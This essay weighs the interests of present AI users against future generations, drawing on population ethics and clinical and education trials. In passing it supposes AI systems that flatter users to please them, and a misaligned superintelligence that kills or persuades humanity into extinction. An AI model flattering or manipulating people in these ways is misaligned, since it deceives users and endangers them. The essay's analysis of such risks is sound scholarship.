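# Present Users and Future Generations in AI Development

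## Whose interests conflict when AI is developed faster or slower?

Companies and governments that develop artificial intelligence (AI) decide how fast to build new systems, when to release them and how much to spend on safety. These decisions help some people and endanger others, often in different generations. A diagnostic system released this year may save patients who would die if it were released ten years later. If rushing the release leaves a dangerous flaw in the system, the people it harms may be small children now or not yet born. Philosophers and economists have long debated what one generation owes the next, mostly in relation to savings, natural resources and the climate. AI differs in that its promised benefits and feared dangers are both very large, and both might arrive within the lifetimes of most people now alive.

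### The people on each side

Present people are everyone alive when a developer or government makes a decision. Present users are those who use AI systems now, to write, program or ask for advice. AI can also help or harm present people who don't use it. For example, a defendant whose sentence is based partly on a program's forecast of reoffending did not choose the program and cannot opt out of it as a customer could.

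Future people are those who will or may be born after the decision. Some of them will be born soon whatever anyone decides about AI, barring a catastrophe. Ritchie and Mathieu (2023), in *How many people die and how many are born each year?*, a page they keep up to date, give 132 million births for 2025. At that rate, about 100 million babies will be born in the next nine months, and nearly all of them have already been conceived. Further out, we can still predict the number of births fairly well, but not which individuals will be born. The United Nations' *World Population Prospects 2024* (2024) attributes about 1.4 billion people, or 79 per cent of the population growth expected by 2054, to today's youthful age structure. So many people are young that the population would keep growing for a few decades even if fertility fell at once to the level at which each generation only replaces itself.

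Which people exist in the distant future, if any, depends on how quickly AI is developed. If AI caused human extinction in 2040, nobody would be alive in 2140. If it did not, who was alive in 2140 would still depend on how AI had changed work, wealth and the ways couples meet. Philosophers disagree about whether people who may never exist can have claims on anyone.

Frontier AI means the most capable general AI models at a given time. Superintelligence would be AI that far exceeds human ability in nearly every intellectual task. Alignment means making an AI system pursue what its developers and users intend. Many writers on AI catastrophe worry about a superintelligence that pursues something else. An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of a permanent loss of humanity's prospects, such as under a worldwide tyranny that nobody could ever overthrow.

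People often compare risks of this kind by their expected value, which is found by multiplying the value of each possible outcome by its probability and adding up the results. A 1 per cent chance of killing all 8.2 billion people on Earth comes to 82 million expected deaths, more than the 63 million deaths from all causes in 2025 on Ritchie and Mathieu's figures.

That sum leaves out everyone who would have been born later, and two families of moral views disagree on whether it should. Person-affecting views hold that an outcome is worse only if it is worse for someone. The narrow version counts only people who already exist, so extinction is bad because those people die, and the births it prevents add nothing to the loss. Impersonal views hold that good lives add value to the world no matter who lives them, so the prevented births may account for far more of the loss than the deaths do.

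### Three different conflicts

The conflict philosophers discuss most is over delay. If more years of alignment research make superintelligence safer, waiting protects future people, but some present people die before the benefits arrive. If, to use invented figures, releasing a superintelligence today carried a 10 per cent chance of killing everyone and twenty years of research would cut that to 1 per cent, waiting would avoid about 740 million expected deaths among people now alive. Over those twenty years, at the present rate, some 1.26 billion people would die of ordinary causes. If a successful superintelligence could have saved roughly two thirds of them or more, release today would mean fewer expected deaths among present people. Counting the generations that extinction would prevent makes waiting much the better choice. The philosopher Nick Bostrom has modelled this choice in detail.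 Present people's interests also differ, since an elderly patient has more to gain from speed than a young child, who has most of a life to lose.

Another conflict arises when people today bear harm for benefits that others will enjoy, or that they themselves may enjoy only later. Job losses are the clearest example. *Why They Disagree* (Koçak, Puranam and Truong, 2026) uses several language models together to break down the arguments of guests on the Lex Fridman podcast into their premises, and compares Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, with the investor Ray Dalio. Both expect AI to eliminate jobs. They disagree about whether the gains will concentrate in a few hands and whether displaced workers will recover without help from policy, and evidence could in principle settle both points. Labour statistics cannot settle their other two disagreements, which are about whether the transition is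 worth the loss of stability and whether a change that is good on average still calls for the state to act.

The remaining conflict is between what satisfies people now and what keeps them, or others, safe in the long run. Developers earn money from systems that people enjoy using. A system may please its users by flattering them, or reach them sooner because its developer cut testing short. The same person may benefit today and be harmed later. Koçak and colleagues found such a dispute over AI companions between Eugenia Kuyda, who founded the companion app Replika, and the neuroscientist Andrew Huberman. Huberman does not dispute her measurements of reduced loneliness, but he doubts that relief from an artificial partner is the benefit anyone meant to measure. If he is right, a company could report satisfied users for years while their lives got no better.

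Slowing frontier AI development affects some of these conflicts much more than others. It gives researchers more time to work on alignment, but it does little for defendants whom courts already score with old programs, and companies could keep flattering users with their existing models.

### What "near-term" and "long-term" run together

*Reconciliation Between Factions Focused on Near-Term and Long-Term Artificial Intelligence* (Baum, 2018) describes two camps among AI experts. "Presentists" think attention should go to existing and near-term AI, while "futurists" think it should go to the potential for radically transformative AI later on. Baum based this division on reading and contact with both camps, not on a survey, and called it a generalisation because some experts accept both claims.

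Only some futurists are motivated by concern for future generations. They reason that if all human lives count equally, and future lives may far outnumber present ones, then a technology that could redirect civilisation outranks nearly everything else, even if the probability is small. Other futurists want to build machines with general intelligence because that is the field's old ambition. Presentists also have mixed motives. Many AI researchers avoid speculating about advanced systems because nobody can test the speculation and because it might damage their reputations. Andrew Ng, one of the best-known of these researchers, compared such worries to fretting about overpopulation on Mars. Kate Crawford, then a researcher at Microsoft, objected that talk of superintelligence drew attention away from discrimination that algorithms were already causing, such as racial bias in the scores that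 American courts use in sentencing. Baum found it ironic that the principle of equality that makes this bias wrong also leads some futurists to pass over it, since the bias may make little difference to the far future.

Baum's remedy was to divide people instead by whether they pursue AI for its intellectual interest or for the benefit of society. This gives the second group common projects, such as research on making any AI system more beneficial. It doesn't settle whose benefit comes first when money or time runs short, which is the issue in all the conflicts described above.

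In *Beyond Near- and Long-Term*, Prunkl and Whittlestone (2020) objected to the labels "near-term" and "long-term". They found that published definitions used these terms for four different things, each a matter of degree: how capable the AI is, how soon it affects society, how certain those effects are, and how extreme they are. They list the choice between people alive today and people who will live later separately, among the underlying moral disagreements. That choice must be explicit when discussing conflicts between generations, because the size of a catastrophe depends on it. Extinction is a loss of about eight billion lives if only people alive today count, and a vastly larger number if future people count too.

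A few cases show how freely the answers combine.

| Case | Whom it reaches | When | How certain | AI required |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biased sentencing scores | Defendants alive now | Already | Fairly well established | Existing |
| Data-hungry AI wears down norms of privacy | Present people and later generations | Over decades | Plausible, hard to measure | Existing |
| More capable AI finds a cure for a common disease | Patients alive then, many of them alive now | Years or decades | Uncertain | Somewhat more advanced |
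| A misaligned superintelligence kills everyone in the 2030s | Mostly people alive now, and everyone who would have followed | Within years | Heavily disputed | Far more advanced |

Prunkl and Whittlestone think researchers had neglected the privacy case because it connects present-day AI to effects far in the future and so belongs to neither camp. Nearly everyone calls the last case "long-term", although its victims include most people alive today.

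In 2016 the AI researcher Oren Etzioni answered Bostrom's warnings about superintelligence with survey data suggesting that experts did not expect it soon. Allan Dafoe, a political scientist, and Stuart Russell, a computer scientist, replied that Bostrom's argument never assumed it was imminent. Prunkl and Whittlestone think this exchange about dates missed the real disagreement, which was about how important the risk was and whether anyone could usefully work on it yet.

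### Why the date still matters

How many of the people at risk from a future AI are alive now depends on when it arrives. According to Baum, Etzioni thought AI more than 25 years away was not worth attention. Counting from 2016, that limit is 2041. Some forecasts made in 2026 give earlier dates, and others give later ones.

The fast forecasts start from measured trends. METR, an organisation that tests AI models, measures the length of tasks that a model completes half the time, in hours of skilled human work. In May 2026 it put Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more. Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead of the forecasting group AI Futures, in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), estimate that such task lengths double every 4 to 4.5 months. If that pace held, they would grow from 16 hours to a working month of about 160 hours in 13 to 15 months, around the middle of 2027. Such a system might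 do a good share of the research that leads to superintelligence, though it would not be a superintelligence itself. This extrapolation goes beyond the range METR can measure well, since METR calls its measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks.

In July 2026, some 1,900 forecasters on the prediction site Metaculus expected the first general AI system in October 2032, a date between the fastest and slowest forecasts. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), from the Forecasting Research Institute, gives the slowest. Its median expert gave an 80 per cent chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that artificial general intelligence existed and, if so, put the date at 2050. Forecasters with strong records on other questions said 2047. Part of the gap between these dates and the Metaculus forecast comes from the definition, since the institute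 asked about AI that outperforms a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation. The institute has also said that recent benchmark results suggest its median expert substantially underestimates progress. The expert median therefore looks more like a late estimate than a neutral one, though this does not show that the fast forecasts are right.

The year 2050 is a convenient test of how much difference the date makes. Ritchie and Mathieu report projections of around 135 million births a year for the next two decades, which gives about 3.2 billion births from late 2026 to the middle of 2050. Around 0.1 billion of these children will have died by then if deaths under the age of five stay near their 2023 level, which the United Nations put below 5 million. Some 3.1 billion people alive in 2050 have therefore not been born yet. They make up nearly a third of the 9.6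 billion people that the Population Institute (2025), citing the UN's medium projection, gives for that year. As a rough check, the Pew Research Center puts the number of people under 25 at 3.3 billion today and 2.9 billion in 2100, and 3.1 billion falls between the two. The number of births is one of the main uncertainties in any population forecast, but with 15 per cent fewer births the share would still be about 29 per cent.

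If a catastrophe killed everyone in 2050, about two thirds of the dead would be people who are alive now. At the Metaculus date of October 2032, the share would be over nine tenths, because only about 0.8 billion of some 8.6 billion people would have been born in the meantime. With either date, someone who gives no weight to future generations could still have strong reason to want a slowdown. An early date also strengthens the case for speed, because more of today's people would live to see what advanced AI might do for them. By 2050, about 1.8 billion of them will have died.

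People may disagree fiercely about AI and extinction even when they agree about whose lives matter, and Koçak and colleagues found something close to this in podcast debates on existential risk. The opposing sides differed mainly in their forecasts and their beliefs about cause and effect. Yann LeCun, an AI scientist who thinks the danger is overstated, and Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist who thinks a superintelligence cannot be controlled indefinitely, both treat extinction as unacceptable. They disagree about how fast capability will arrive and whether anyone could recover from a failure. The evidence comes from a single, technically oriented podcast, and speakers left 42.5 per cent of their value judgements unstated, so the software had to infer them. A guest who counted or excluded future generations without saying so could easily have appeared to have no view on them.

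## Do people who do not yet exist have claims on us?

People who leave future generations out of decisions about AI often say that future people are hypothetical. Someone who does not exist wants nothing and cannot complain, so it seems odd to say that an AI developer owes her anything. "Hypothetical" can mean that future people do not exist yet, that they may never exist, or that our choices determine which of them will exist. The fact that they do not exist yet matters very little. The possibility that they never will is some reason to deny that anyone has a duty to create them. Because our choices determine who will exist, it is hard to say whom we wrong if we leave a worse world behind.

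### They do not exist yet

Suppose a company sells hospital ventilator software in 2027, and an unnoticed fault in it injures a newborn in 2037. The fault had no effect on who was born. Nobody would accept the defence that the baby did not exist when the company skipped its tests. Bennett (1978), in *On maximizing happiness*, argued along these lines that when it is wrong to create a miserable person, the reason is the misery an actual person will suffer, not a danger to a merely possible one.

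Many economic models give later benefits less weight. When the only reason is that the benefits come later, this is called pure time preference. At a yearly rate r, a benefit t years away counts for 1/(1 + r)^t of the same benefit today. At 3 per cent, a benefit 100 years away counts for about one nineteenth. At the same rate, one death today would outweigh the deaths of 8.2 billion people 800 years from now.

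The Cambridge mathematician Frank Ramsey, who worked out in 1928 how much a nation should save, thought that discounting wellbeing because it comes later was indefensible and blamed the practice on a weak imagination. In *Against the Social Discount Rate* (1992), the economist Tyler Cowen and the philosopher Derek Parfit argued that each of the usual reasons for discounting supports a discount for something other than time. Greaves, MacAskill and Thornley, in *The Moral Case for Long-Term Thinking*, likewise start from the premise that the moral importance of an event does not depend on its date.

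If later people will be richer than we are, that is one good reason to discount money they receive. Economists often write the discount rate for money as r = δ + ηg, where δ is pure time preference, g is the growth rate of consumption per person, and η measures how fast extra money loses value as people get richer. With δ at zero, growth of 2 per cent and η at 1.5, the rate is still 3 per cent. An economist can therefore use that rate to assess a new road without thinking that later people matter less. But the wealth discount applies to money, and a broken leg hurts as much in a rich century as in a poor one. An AI policy might also leave people in 2126 poorer than people are now, in which case g would be negative and extra money would be worth more to them than to us.

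Uncertainty is another good reason to discount future benefits, since nobody may be there to enjoy them. If humanity faced a 0.1 per cent chance of extinction every year, it would have a 90 per cent chance of surviving a century, so a benefit 100 years away should count for nine tenths of its full value. To discount it to one nineteenth for this reason, you would have to believe that humanity has about a 95 per cent chance of dying out within 100 years. Anyone who believed that would have good reason to spend heavily on reducing the risk. A fixed discount also leaves out part of any decision about AI safety, because the policy chosen may change the chance of extinction.

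A better argument for pure time preference than mere distance in time is that, if later welfare counts fully and investment keeps earning returns, each generation may have to save a very large share of its income for the many that follow. That is a serious problem, but a limit on how much any generation must give up would solve it directly, without treating pain in 2126 as less bad than pain today.

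### They may never exist

Critics of utilitarianism, the doctrine that we should promote happiness, used to object that it would oblige people to have as many happy children as possible. In *Utilitarianism and New Generations*, Narveson (1967) denied this. Decades later, Narveson summed up the paper's main point: utilitarianism requires "making people happy" but not "making happy people".

Narveson imagined a country called Fervia whose king announces that the general happiness of the Fervians is about to rise, because a city of extremely happy Martians will soon join the country. The average goes up, but no Fervian is any happier. The king has only changed the group he is averaging over. He thought that parents who claim to increase happiness by having a happy child make the same mistake. The existing population is no happier, apart from any side effects, and the child is not happier than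 she was before, because she did not exist before.

Narveson argued that parents can do wrong by having a child who will be miserable, even though she was not better off before she existed. If everyone has a duty to prevent suffering where they can, a couple who knowingly have a child with a lifelong painful disease break it, because someone then suffers whose suffering they could have prevented. A couple who decide against having a happy child break no duty to make people happy, because there is no one they have failed to make happy.

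McMahan (1981), in *Problems of Population Theory*, used the name "the Asymmetry" for the view that the prospect of a miserable life is a strong moral reason against creating someone, while the prospect of a good life is little or no moral reason in favour. Most people find both halves plausible, but McMahan showed that Narveson's theory could not easily support them together. If conceiving a child cannot make her better or worse off, as Narveson insisted, then it cannot harm the miserable child. To repair the theory, McMahan suggested allowing that coming into existence can be good or bad for someone, and requiring every wrong act to have a victim. Conceiving a miserable child would then have a victim, but not conceiving a happy child would have none, because that child never exists.

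With this revision, the Asymmetry is a coherent reason to deny a duty to create future people, but not to ignore those who will exist. A mechanic who promises to repair any car that comes into the garage tomorrow is bound by that promise even though none may come. A duty not to ruin the lives of whoever is alive in 2150 can be conditional in the same way.

Narveson went further and denied that a universe with people in it is, as such, morally better than an empty one. The philosopher J. J. C. Smart had said he preferred a universe of two million happy beings to one of a million equally happy beings, and Narveson called this preference a matter of taste. Many people would be reluctant to say the same of humanity's survival.

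### Which people exist depends on the choice

McMahan's repair fails in a different kind of case. A woman has a temporary condition that would leave any child she conceives now with a disability. If she waits, she will have a healthy child, but it will be a different child. If she conceives now and the child's life is worth living, it is hard to identify anyone she has harmed.

The non-identity problem is based on the claim that a person would never have existed if her parents had conceived at a different time (Parfit, 1984, *The Non-Identity Problem*). Any large social policy changes when people conceive and whom they marry, and the effects spread through later generations. Parfit asked how many of us could truly claim that we would still have been born if railways had never been invented.

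In Derek Parfit's best-known example, a community decides to use up its resources instead of conserving them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Nonidentity Problem* describes the result: people are slightly better off for the next two centuries than they would have been under conservation, but after that life is much worse for a long time, though still worth living. By then, the people alive owe their existence to the decision, and conservation would have given the better life to different people.

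A decision about when to release an AI system can have the same structure. Suppose a government can allow the release of a powerful system in 2027, or delay it until 2032 while researchers work on its flaws. Early release makes people a little richer for several generations. It also gives a few firms permanent control of the economy, which leaves people in the twenty-third century much poorer and less free than they could have been. The release date also affects who is born. In 2028 the system causes an office to close where two people would have met in 2030, and they marry others instead. Another couple still meet, but their working hours change and they conceive a month later than they would have.

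Small changes like these add up quickly. Suppose early release altered only one conception in five in every generation. Four fifths of the first generation would have existed either way. Someone in the fifth generation would have existed either way only if her own conception and those of her 30 ancestors conceived since the release were all unchanged. If these events were independent, the probability would be 0.8^31, or about one in a thousand. In reality, the release would barely affect some communities, so the share of people who would have existed either way would fall more slowly, but it might still reach zero within a few centuries.

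Somebody born in 2230 after the early release therefore can't say that waiting would have been better for her. This problem doesn't apply to people alive when the government decides, or to babies already conceived, because they are the same people whatever it chooses. If engineers ignore a known fault in 2050 and it causes a catastrophe that year, they harm everyone it kills, including those who exist only because of the early release.

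The philosopher Thomas Schwartz accepted the argument's conclusion that we have no obligation to avoid lowering the quality of life in the further future. He could not see how we could have an obligation that we owe to nobody in particular. McMahan found no defence of that premise in Schwartz's essay and thought most readers would sooner give it up than accept the conclusion.

### Three replies

Those who want to reject Schwartz's conclusion can say that an outcome may be worse without being worse for anyone. In a later paper, Parfit argued that if more people are going to exist, it is better in itself if they are people whose lives are more worth living. He thought we could justifiably ignore effects on the number of people where we cannot predict them. His claim easily explains what is wrong with depletion and with the early release. Comparing populations of different sizes is harder. If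 we add up welfare, we arrive at what philosophers call the repugnant conclusion, that a vast population whose lives are barely worth living is better than a smaller one whose lives are excellent. Parfit's limited claim does not lead to this conclusion, but we can't use it to compare a future containing ten billion people with an empty one.

Another reply appeals to rights that any future person will hold. We don't know who will be alive in 2230, but we know they will have a right not to live under a tyranny. If we make a tyranny inevitable, we wrong them. The usual objection is that they would not have existed without the tyranny, so if they are glad to be alive they might waive the right. Perhaps some would, but others might refuse, and nobody can waive it on their behalf. A more serious limitation is that rights usually protect people only from treatment below some minimum. The reply is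 therefore a strong argument against early release if the release leads to tyranny, but a much weaker one if it merely leaves people less prosperous than those who would otherwise have existed.

The remaining reply relies on the overlap between generations. Adults today owe something to the children already alive, and those children will owe something similar to their own, which they can't provide if we leave them nothing to pass on. At each step there is an actual person with a claim. This reply covers most of the people who would face dangers expected within a few decades, since about two thirds of the people who will be alive in 2050 have already been born. The reply is weaker when a harm skips generations. In the example above, early release benefits today's children and probably their children too, so they can object only if they care about what happens after them.

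### Better without being obligatory

Strong longtermism is the view that the long-run future mainly determines what is best to do now. Even if this is true, it does not follow that we have a duty to do what is best, because we may often do less. Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill, who defend the view, try to establish such a duty with what Mogensen, in *Staking Our Future*, calls the Stakes Principle: when enough value is at stake, personal sacrifices and individual rights become insignificant by comparison, and we should do whatever is best.

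Mogensen thinks the principle is false. He uses the philosopher T. M. Scanlon's case of Jones, who is receiving painful shocks in the transmitter room of a television station. Rescuing him would interrupt a World Cup match. The combined enjoyment of enough viewers could be worth more than sparing Jones, yet many of us think we should save him however many people are watching. If that's right, increasing the total value at stake does not always create a duty.

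However, the case compares a serious harm with trivial losses, whereas future people may have as much at stake as Jones. One could answer that a typical longtermist project gives each future person only a tiny chance of a large benefit, so each person's stake is trivial too. Mogensen rejects this answer because it implies that we should save one identified patient instead of vaccinating everybody, even if the vaccine would save millions.

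His main argument rests instead on the non-identity problem. If Hiroko conceives now, her child will be born blind. If she waits a year, she will have a different child who can see. Mogensen grants that waiting would be better, assuming that blindness makes a life go less well, but he doubts that she must wait. She could permissibly have the blind child if her only alternative were to have no child, and she could permissibly have no child if her only alternative were to have a sighted one. Anyone who says she may not have the blind child when she could have a sighted one has to explain why having both options creates a duty. It doesn't help to say that childlessness would be a sacrifice for her, since we can suppose she would be equally content with any of these outcomes.

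Mogensen adds that if Hiroko could permissibly refuse to wait once, she could do so repeatedly, and the total loss of value could grow without limit. He also notes that our intuitions seem to depend on what is normal. Few people think a woman must delay pregnancy to have a child with extraordinary eyesight, and most improvements to the far future would probably benefit people who would already be doing well by present standards.

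To explain this, Mogensen borrows a distinction from the philosopher Joshua Gert between reasons that justify an act and reasons that require it. For example, you may break a promise to meet a friend for lunch to save a life at great risk to yourself, but you don't have to take that risk, even if you would otherwise spend the afternoon playing video games. Mogensen suggests that good future lives give us reasons that justify sacrifices but don't require them, while miserable future lives give us reasons that can also require us to act.

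The intuition that one would wait in Hiroko's place remains strong, and shifting the burden of proof does not remove it. Her case also differs from an AI company's. We give people a great deal of freedom over whether and when to have children, even when they would lose nothing by choosing differently, but it's far from obvious that a company has similar freedom over the living conditions of everyone born after 2200. Mogensen's argument also covers only raising the average welfare of future people. He sets aside whether it is good to have more of them, and he does not excuse anyone who creates miserable lives.

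### What the Asymmetry still requires

Thomas (2019), in *The Asymmetry, Uncertainty, and the Long Term*, asked how much we would still have to do for the future if we accepted the Asymmetry and had no duty to create happy people. The answer depends on two further choices. The first is between "wide" views, on which we should improve future lives even if different people will live them, and "narrow" views, on which we need not do so as long as the lives are good anyway. The second is between "hard" views, on which we may not make existing people worse off merely to create happy people, and "soft" views, on which the good lives can justify doing so but don't require it.

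Thomas thinks the wide, hard combination is probably the most popular. In an invented example of how it works, eight people stand for everyone alive today, and a life at zero is just barely not worth having.

| Option | Present people | Later people |
|---|---|---|
| Early release | 8 people at 50 each | 10 people at 20 each |
| Late release | 8 people at 49 each | 12 different people at 40 each |
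| No more births | 8 people at 50 each | None |

Late release leaves present people 8 units worse off in total than early release. Ten of the twelve later people are matched with the ten who would have lived after an early release, and each is 20 units better off, a gain of 200. The two extra people have good lives, but these add nothing to the total here. Late release is therefore better by 192 units, and present people must accept their loss. When some outcomes are uncertain, Thomas does the same calculation with expected numbers of people and expected welfare.

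If the choice is between late release and no more births, all twelve later people are extra, so their good lives add nothing. Present people lose 8 units under late release, so the hard view says we ought to choose no more births. If the choice is between early release and no more births, present people fare equally well and either choice is allowed. So we ought to prefer late release to early release, and no more births to late release, but we need not prefer no more births to early release. Thomas accepts that the Asymmetry probably leads to inconsistencies of this sort and suggests borrowing from voting theory, where majority preferences can also form cycles.

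On a narrow view, early release would be better in the first comparison, because the later people have good lives and no complaint. But if their lives were miserable, say at −5 each, their combined −50 would outweigh the 8 units that present people lose by waiting. Thomas concludes that very many versions of the Asymmetry support work to make bad future lives rarer and less bad. So even people who see nothing wrong with an empty future could justify real sacrifices now to prevent an AI-enabled tyranny that made its subjects' lives not worth living.

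### A worse world and an empty one

Leaving future people a worse world is different from leaving no future people at all. In *If Artificial Superintelligence Were to Cause Our Extinction*, Torres (2025) distinguishes the process of going extinct, which can involve terror, pain and billions of early deaths, from the condition of being extinct, which means only that nobody exists any more.

If a superintelligence used honest arguments to persuade everyone to stop having children, humanity could die out peacefully over 120 years. On what Torres calls equivalence views, extinction is exactly as bad as the process that brings it about, so this extinction would not be bad. On further-loss views it would be a colossal loss even though nobody was killed, either because of the happiness future people would have had or because science and art would end with us. Parfit, who held a further-loss view,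 thought the difference between a war that kills 99 per cent of humanity and one that kills everyone was much greater than the difference between the first war and peace. Pro-extinctionists think an empty world would be better than the present one, but most reject killing as a way to bring it about.

Torres, who leans towards an equivalence view, still thinks we have very strong reason to prevent a superintelligence from killing everyone. More than eight billion people would die early. Those who saw it coming might also suffer a despair that ordinary disasters do not cause, because they could not take comfort in the thought that life would go on. People who disagree completely about the value of future generations can therefore agree that a violent extinction must not happen. They will disagree about how much more present people should give up to make it less likely, since only further-loss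 views count the absence of later generations as a loss on top of the deaths.

People can mean different things by "extinction." Bostrom once defined humanity as intelligent life originating on Earth. Torres points out that on this definition, humanity could survive as a superintelligence that had killed every human being.

Many people feel that extinction would be the worst possible outcome. In *Can We Explain the Extinction Intuition*, Roberts (2025) worries that this seems to make extinction worse even than survival that makes life much worse for many existing or future people. People who judge outcomes by total welfare can avoid this implication, because enough misery would make survival worse than an empty world. Avoiding it is harder for people who value humanity's existence for its own sake. Fanciullo argues that any such extra value will eventually conflict with the welfare of future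 lives, and that its defenders have no plausible way to settle the conflict. For example, if a superintelligence kept humanity going for a million years in permanent misery, they would have to say how much of that misery the species' survival was worth.

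## What can people alive today claim from AI developers?

The Brussels think tank CEPS, in *The longtermist fear of a future malevolent superintelligence is hindering our progress* (2024), objected that longtermists give people alive today no special claim on policy. If pain in 2126 matters as much as pain now, being alive now is no reason to come first. But a developer may still owe people alive today something because of their needs, agreements and losses.

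Penda Health, a chain of clinics in Nairobi, is a good test case. Most of its patients see a clinical officer, who has three years of training and a year's internship. In 2025 Penda gave some of these officers AI Consult, a program that uses OpenAI's GPT-4o model to check their notes and warn them about likely mistakes.

### Grounds for a claim now

A child with pneumonia needs the right drug this week. A child who catches pneumonia in 2060 will need it just as badly, so urgency doesn't make the first child more important. But only people alive now can help her, while others can help the later child, probably with better medicine. That is a good reason to treat her first, but not to risk something that later doctors could never undo. Urgent need therefore adds to what developers owe and affects what they should do first, but it doesn't outrank the claims of future people.

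Special duties to the people a developer serves can sometimes outrank those claims. If OpenAI supplies a model for Penda's clinics, it owes Penda honest information about the model's failures, and Penda owes its patients competent care. A doctor may not secretly give her patient second-best treatment because the savings would do more good elsewhere. Similarly, a developer may not secretly sell its customers a worse product to pay for research that will benefit people in 2200. But a company may not endanger other people, including those not yet born, to fulfil its duties to customers.

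People may also have a claim because they have come to rely on a service. If Penda reorganised its clinics around AI Consult and OpenAI then withdrew the model overnight, patients might be worse off than if Penda had never used it. Users attached to GPT-4o had a similar complaint when OpenAI withdrew it. Only living people can have relied on a service so far, so this claim can hold against the competing claims of future people. It entitles users to a warning and time to adjust, and perhaps to continued access for a while, but not to a more powerful model.

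Unlike future people, people alive today can consent or object. *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial of AI Consult that ran from April to July 2025. The researchers sought written consent from every patient, and 322 refused. Each patient's refusal could be final because it concerned only their own care. Nobody can opt out of a superintelligence this way, since one that killed everyone would also kill the people who had objected. Living people can reasonably demand that developers explain such risks and listen to objections. But their agreement can't commit people who have had no chance to object, just as we don't treat a baby's silence as consent to an operation.

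Finally, anyone a project harms has a claim to protection or compensation, whether or not they use the product. Future people have this claim as much as present people do, because a flaw in a system may injure either. The claim is stronger for non-users than for users, who at least get something in return.

### What the trials found

People's needs give them a claim on AI developers only if AI can meet those needs. Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues (2025), in *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care*, studied visits to 15 Penda clinics between January and April 2025. They report 39,849 visits, although their two groups add up to 39,579. Penda randomly chose half the clinicians at each clinic to have AI Consult. Whenever one of them finished a field in a patient's record, the program checked it in the background and showed a green tick, a yellow bell or, for serious problems, a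 red warning. The clinician had to acknowledge a red warning but could then ignore it.

A panel of 108 doctors, who did not know which clinicians had the tool, rated a random sample of 5,666 visits. In the main part of the study, from March onwards, clinicians with AI Consult made 16 per cent fewer diagnostic errors and 13 per cent fewer treatment errors. That is one diagnostic error avoided per 18 visits and one treatment error avoided per 14.

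Fewer errors in the notes may not mean healthier patients. When Penda phoned eight days later, 3.8 per cent of patients in the AI group and 4.3 per cent in the other group said they were not feeling better. A difference that small could easily be due to chance, and about 60 per cent of patients did not respond. OpenAI also funded the study and took part in the analysis.

Agweyu and colleagues tested an almost identical tool and made patients' health the main outcome. They randomised 103 clinical officers at 16 Penda clinics and enrolled 9,691 patients. Treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2 per cent of patients whose clinicians had the tool and 2.0 per cent of the others. After adjusting for differences between clinicians and clinics, the researchers estimated that the tool prevented about five failures per 1,000 patients, with a plausible range from 13 fewer failures to one more. Expert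 reviewers again found better diagnoses and treatment plans in the notes of clinicians who had the tool. They also judged about 4 per cent of a sample of red alerts to be at least somewhat unsafe or inappropriate. The tool probably improves what clinicians do, but its effect on patients' health is small, if there is one. Because the tool costs about four US cents per patient, even a small effect could be worth the cost.

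*From Chalkboards to Chatbots* (De Simone, Tiberti and colleagues, 2025) reports a World Bank randomised trial of AI as an after-school tutor in Edo State, Nigeria. For six weeks, first-year senior secondary pupils practised English with Microsoft Copilot, which then ran on GPT-4. The programme raised scores by 0.31 standard deviations on a test of English, digital skills and knowledge of AI. If scores follow a bell curve, that gain would lift an average pupil above about 62 per cent of the comparison group. The gain on English alone, the trial's main outcome, was 0.23 standard deviations, enough to lift her above about 59 per cent.

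The Nigerian newspaper BusinessDay reported these gains as equivalent to 1.5 to 2 years of regular schooling. Researchers usually calculate such figures by dividing the effect by pupils' normal yearly gain. If the 1.5 to 2 years came from the overall score, the assumed yearly gain was only about 0.16 to 0.21 standard deviations. At that rate, the English result equals about 1.1 to 1.5 years. This means pupils improved on one test in six weeks by about as much as they normally would in that many years, in a school system where normal progress is slow, not that they learned two years of the syllabus. The overall score also included questions about AI and digital skills, which anyone would answer better after using a chatbot for six weeks.

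San Martin and Sajid (2025), who check research for the World Bank, reran the analysis and reproduced every result in the paper. This makes a coding mistake unlikely, but they did not run a second trial with new pupils. Teachers also worked with the pupils throughout, as the Czech newspaper Hospodářské noviny noted, so nobody can tell how much of the gain came from the chatbot alone.

Neither programme reached everyone who needed it. At Penda, clinicians with AI Consult resolved many more red warnings once managers began coaching them. But the clinicians who left the most warnings unresolved got worse towards the end, and their patients probably gained little. Penda is a private urban chain with electronic records and regular audits. A family in a village without a clinic may need help more and would get none from AI Consult.

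### Access to old models or faster development of new ones

Hospodářské noviny used the Edo result to argue that much of the harm from slowing AI development falls on the poorest people. It called for heavy investment in safety so that AI can advance as fast as possible. But the pupils used GPT-4 and the clinicians used GPT-4o. Slowing the development of frontier models would not take away either model, and more schools and clinics could adopt them during a pause.

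Korom and colleagues, several of whom work at OpenAI, wrote that the main bottleneck in health AI was now putting models to use, rather than improving them. Their results support this. In the first month, the tool reduced treatment errors by about 4 per cent, which was statistically indistinguishable from no effect. Penda then made the tool faster, coached its clinicians and showed them how they compared with colleagues, and the reduction rose to 13 per cent with the same underlying model.

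Someone who favours faster AI development can reply that every existing model was once new. If developers had stopped in 2021, neither programme could have run on these models. Hospodářské noviny writes that the AI in today's basic subscriptions is far better than what the pupils had in 2024, and Agweyu and colleagues also expect newer models to perform better. These points are reasonable, and the trials are some evidence that past progress has helped people in poorer countries. But we can't estimate from this evidence how much the next model would add, or how many deaths faster AI might prevent.

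### Identified and statistical people

Njeri, a clinical officer in Nairobi, credits AI Consult with helping her catch an infant's heart murmur she would otherwise have missed (Michigan Public, 2026). A specialist confirmed a heart defect and started treatment. The boy is an identified person, someone we can point to. The tool may have saved five patients per 1,000 from treatment failure, and these are statistical people because nobody can say which patients they were.

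Suppose a clinic can afford either surgery for one infant who will almost certainly die without it, or scans for 10,000 newborns that would find three equally deadly defects in time to treat them. Many people would feel that the infant comes first. One defence is that his near-certain death seems to give him a stronger complaint than a 3 in 10,000 risk gives any of the newborns. This defence works better when chance has yet to determine who will be hurt. Here, three of the newborns already have a defect that puts them in as much danger as the infant, and the only difference is that we don't yet know who they are.

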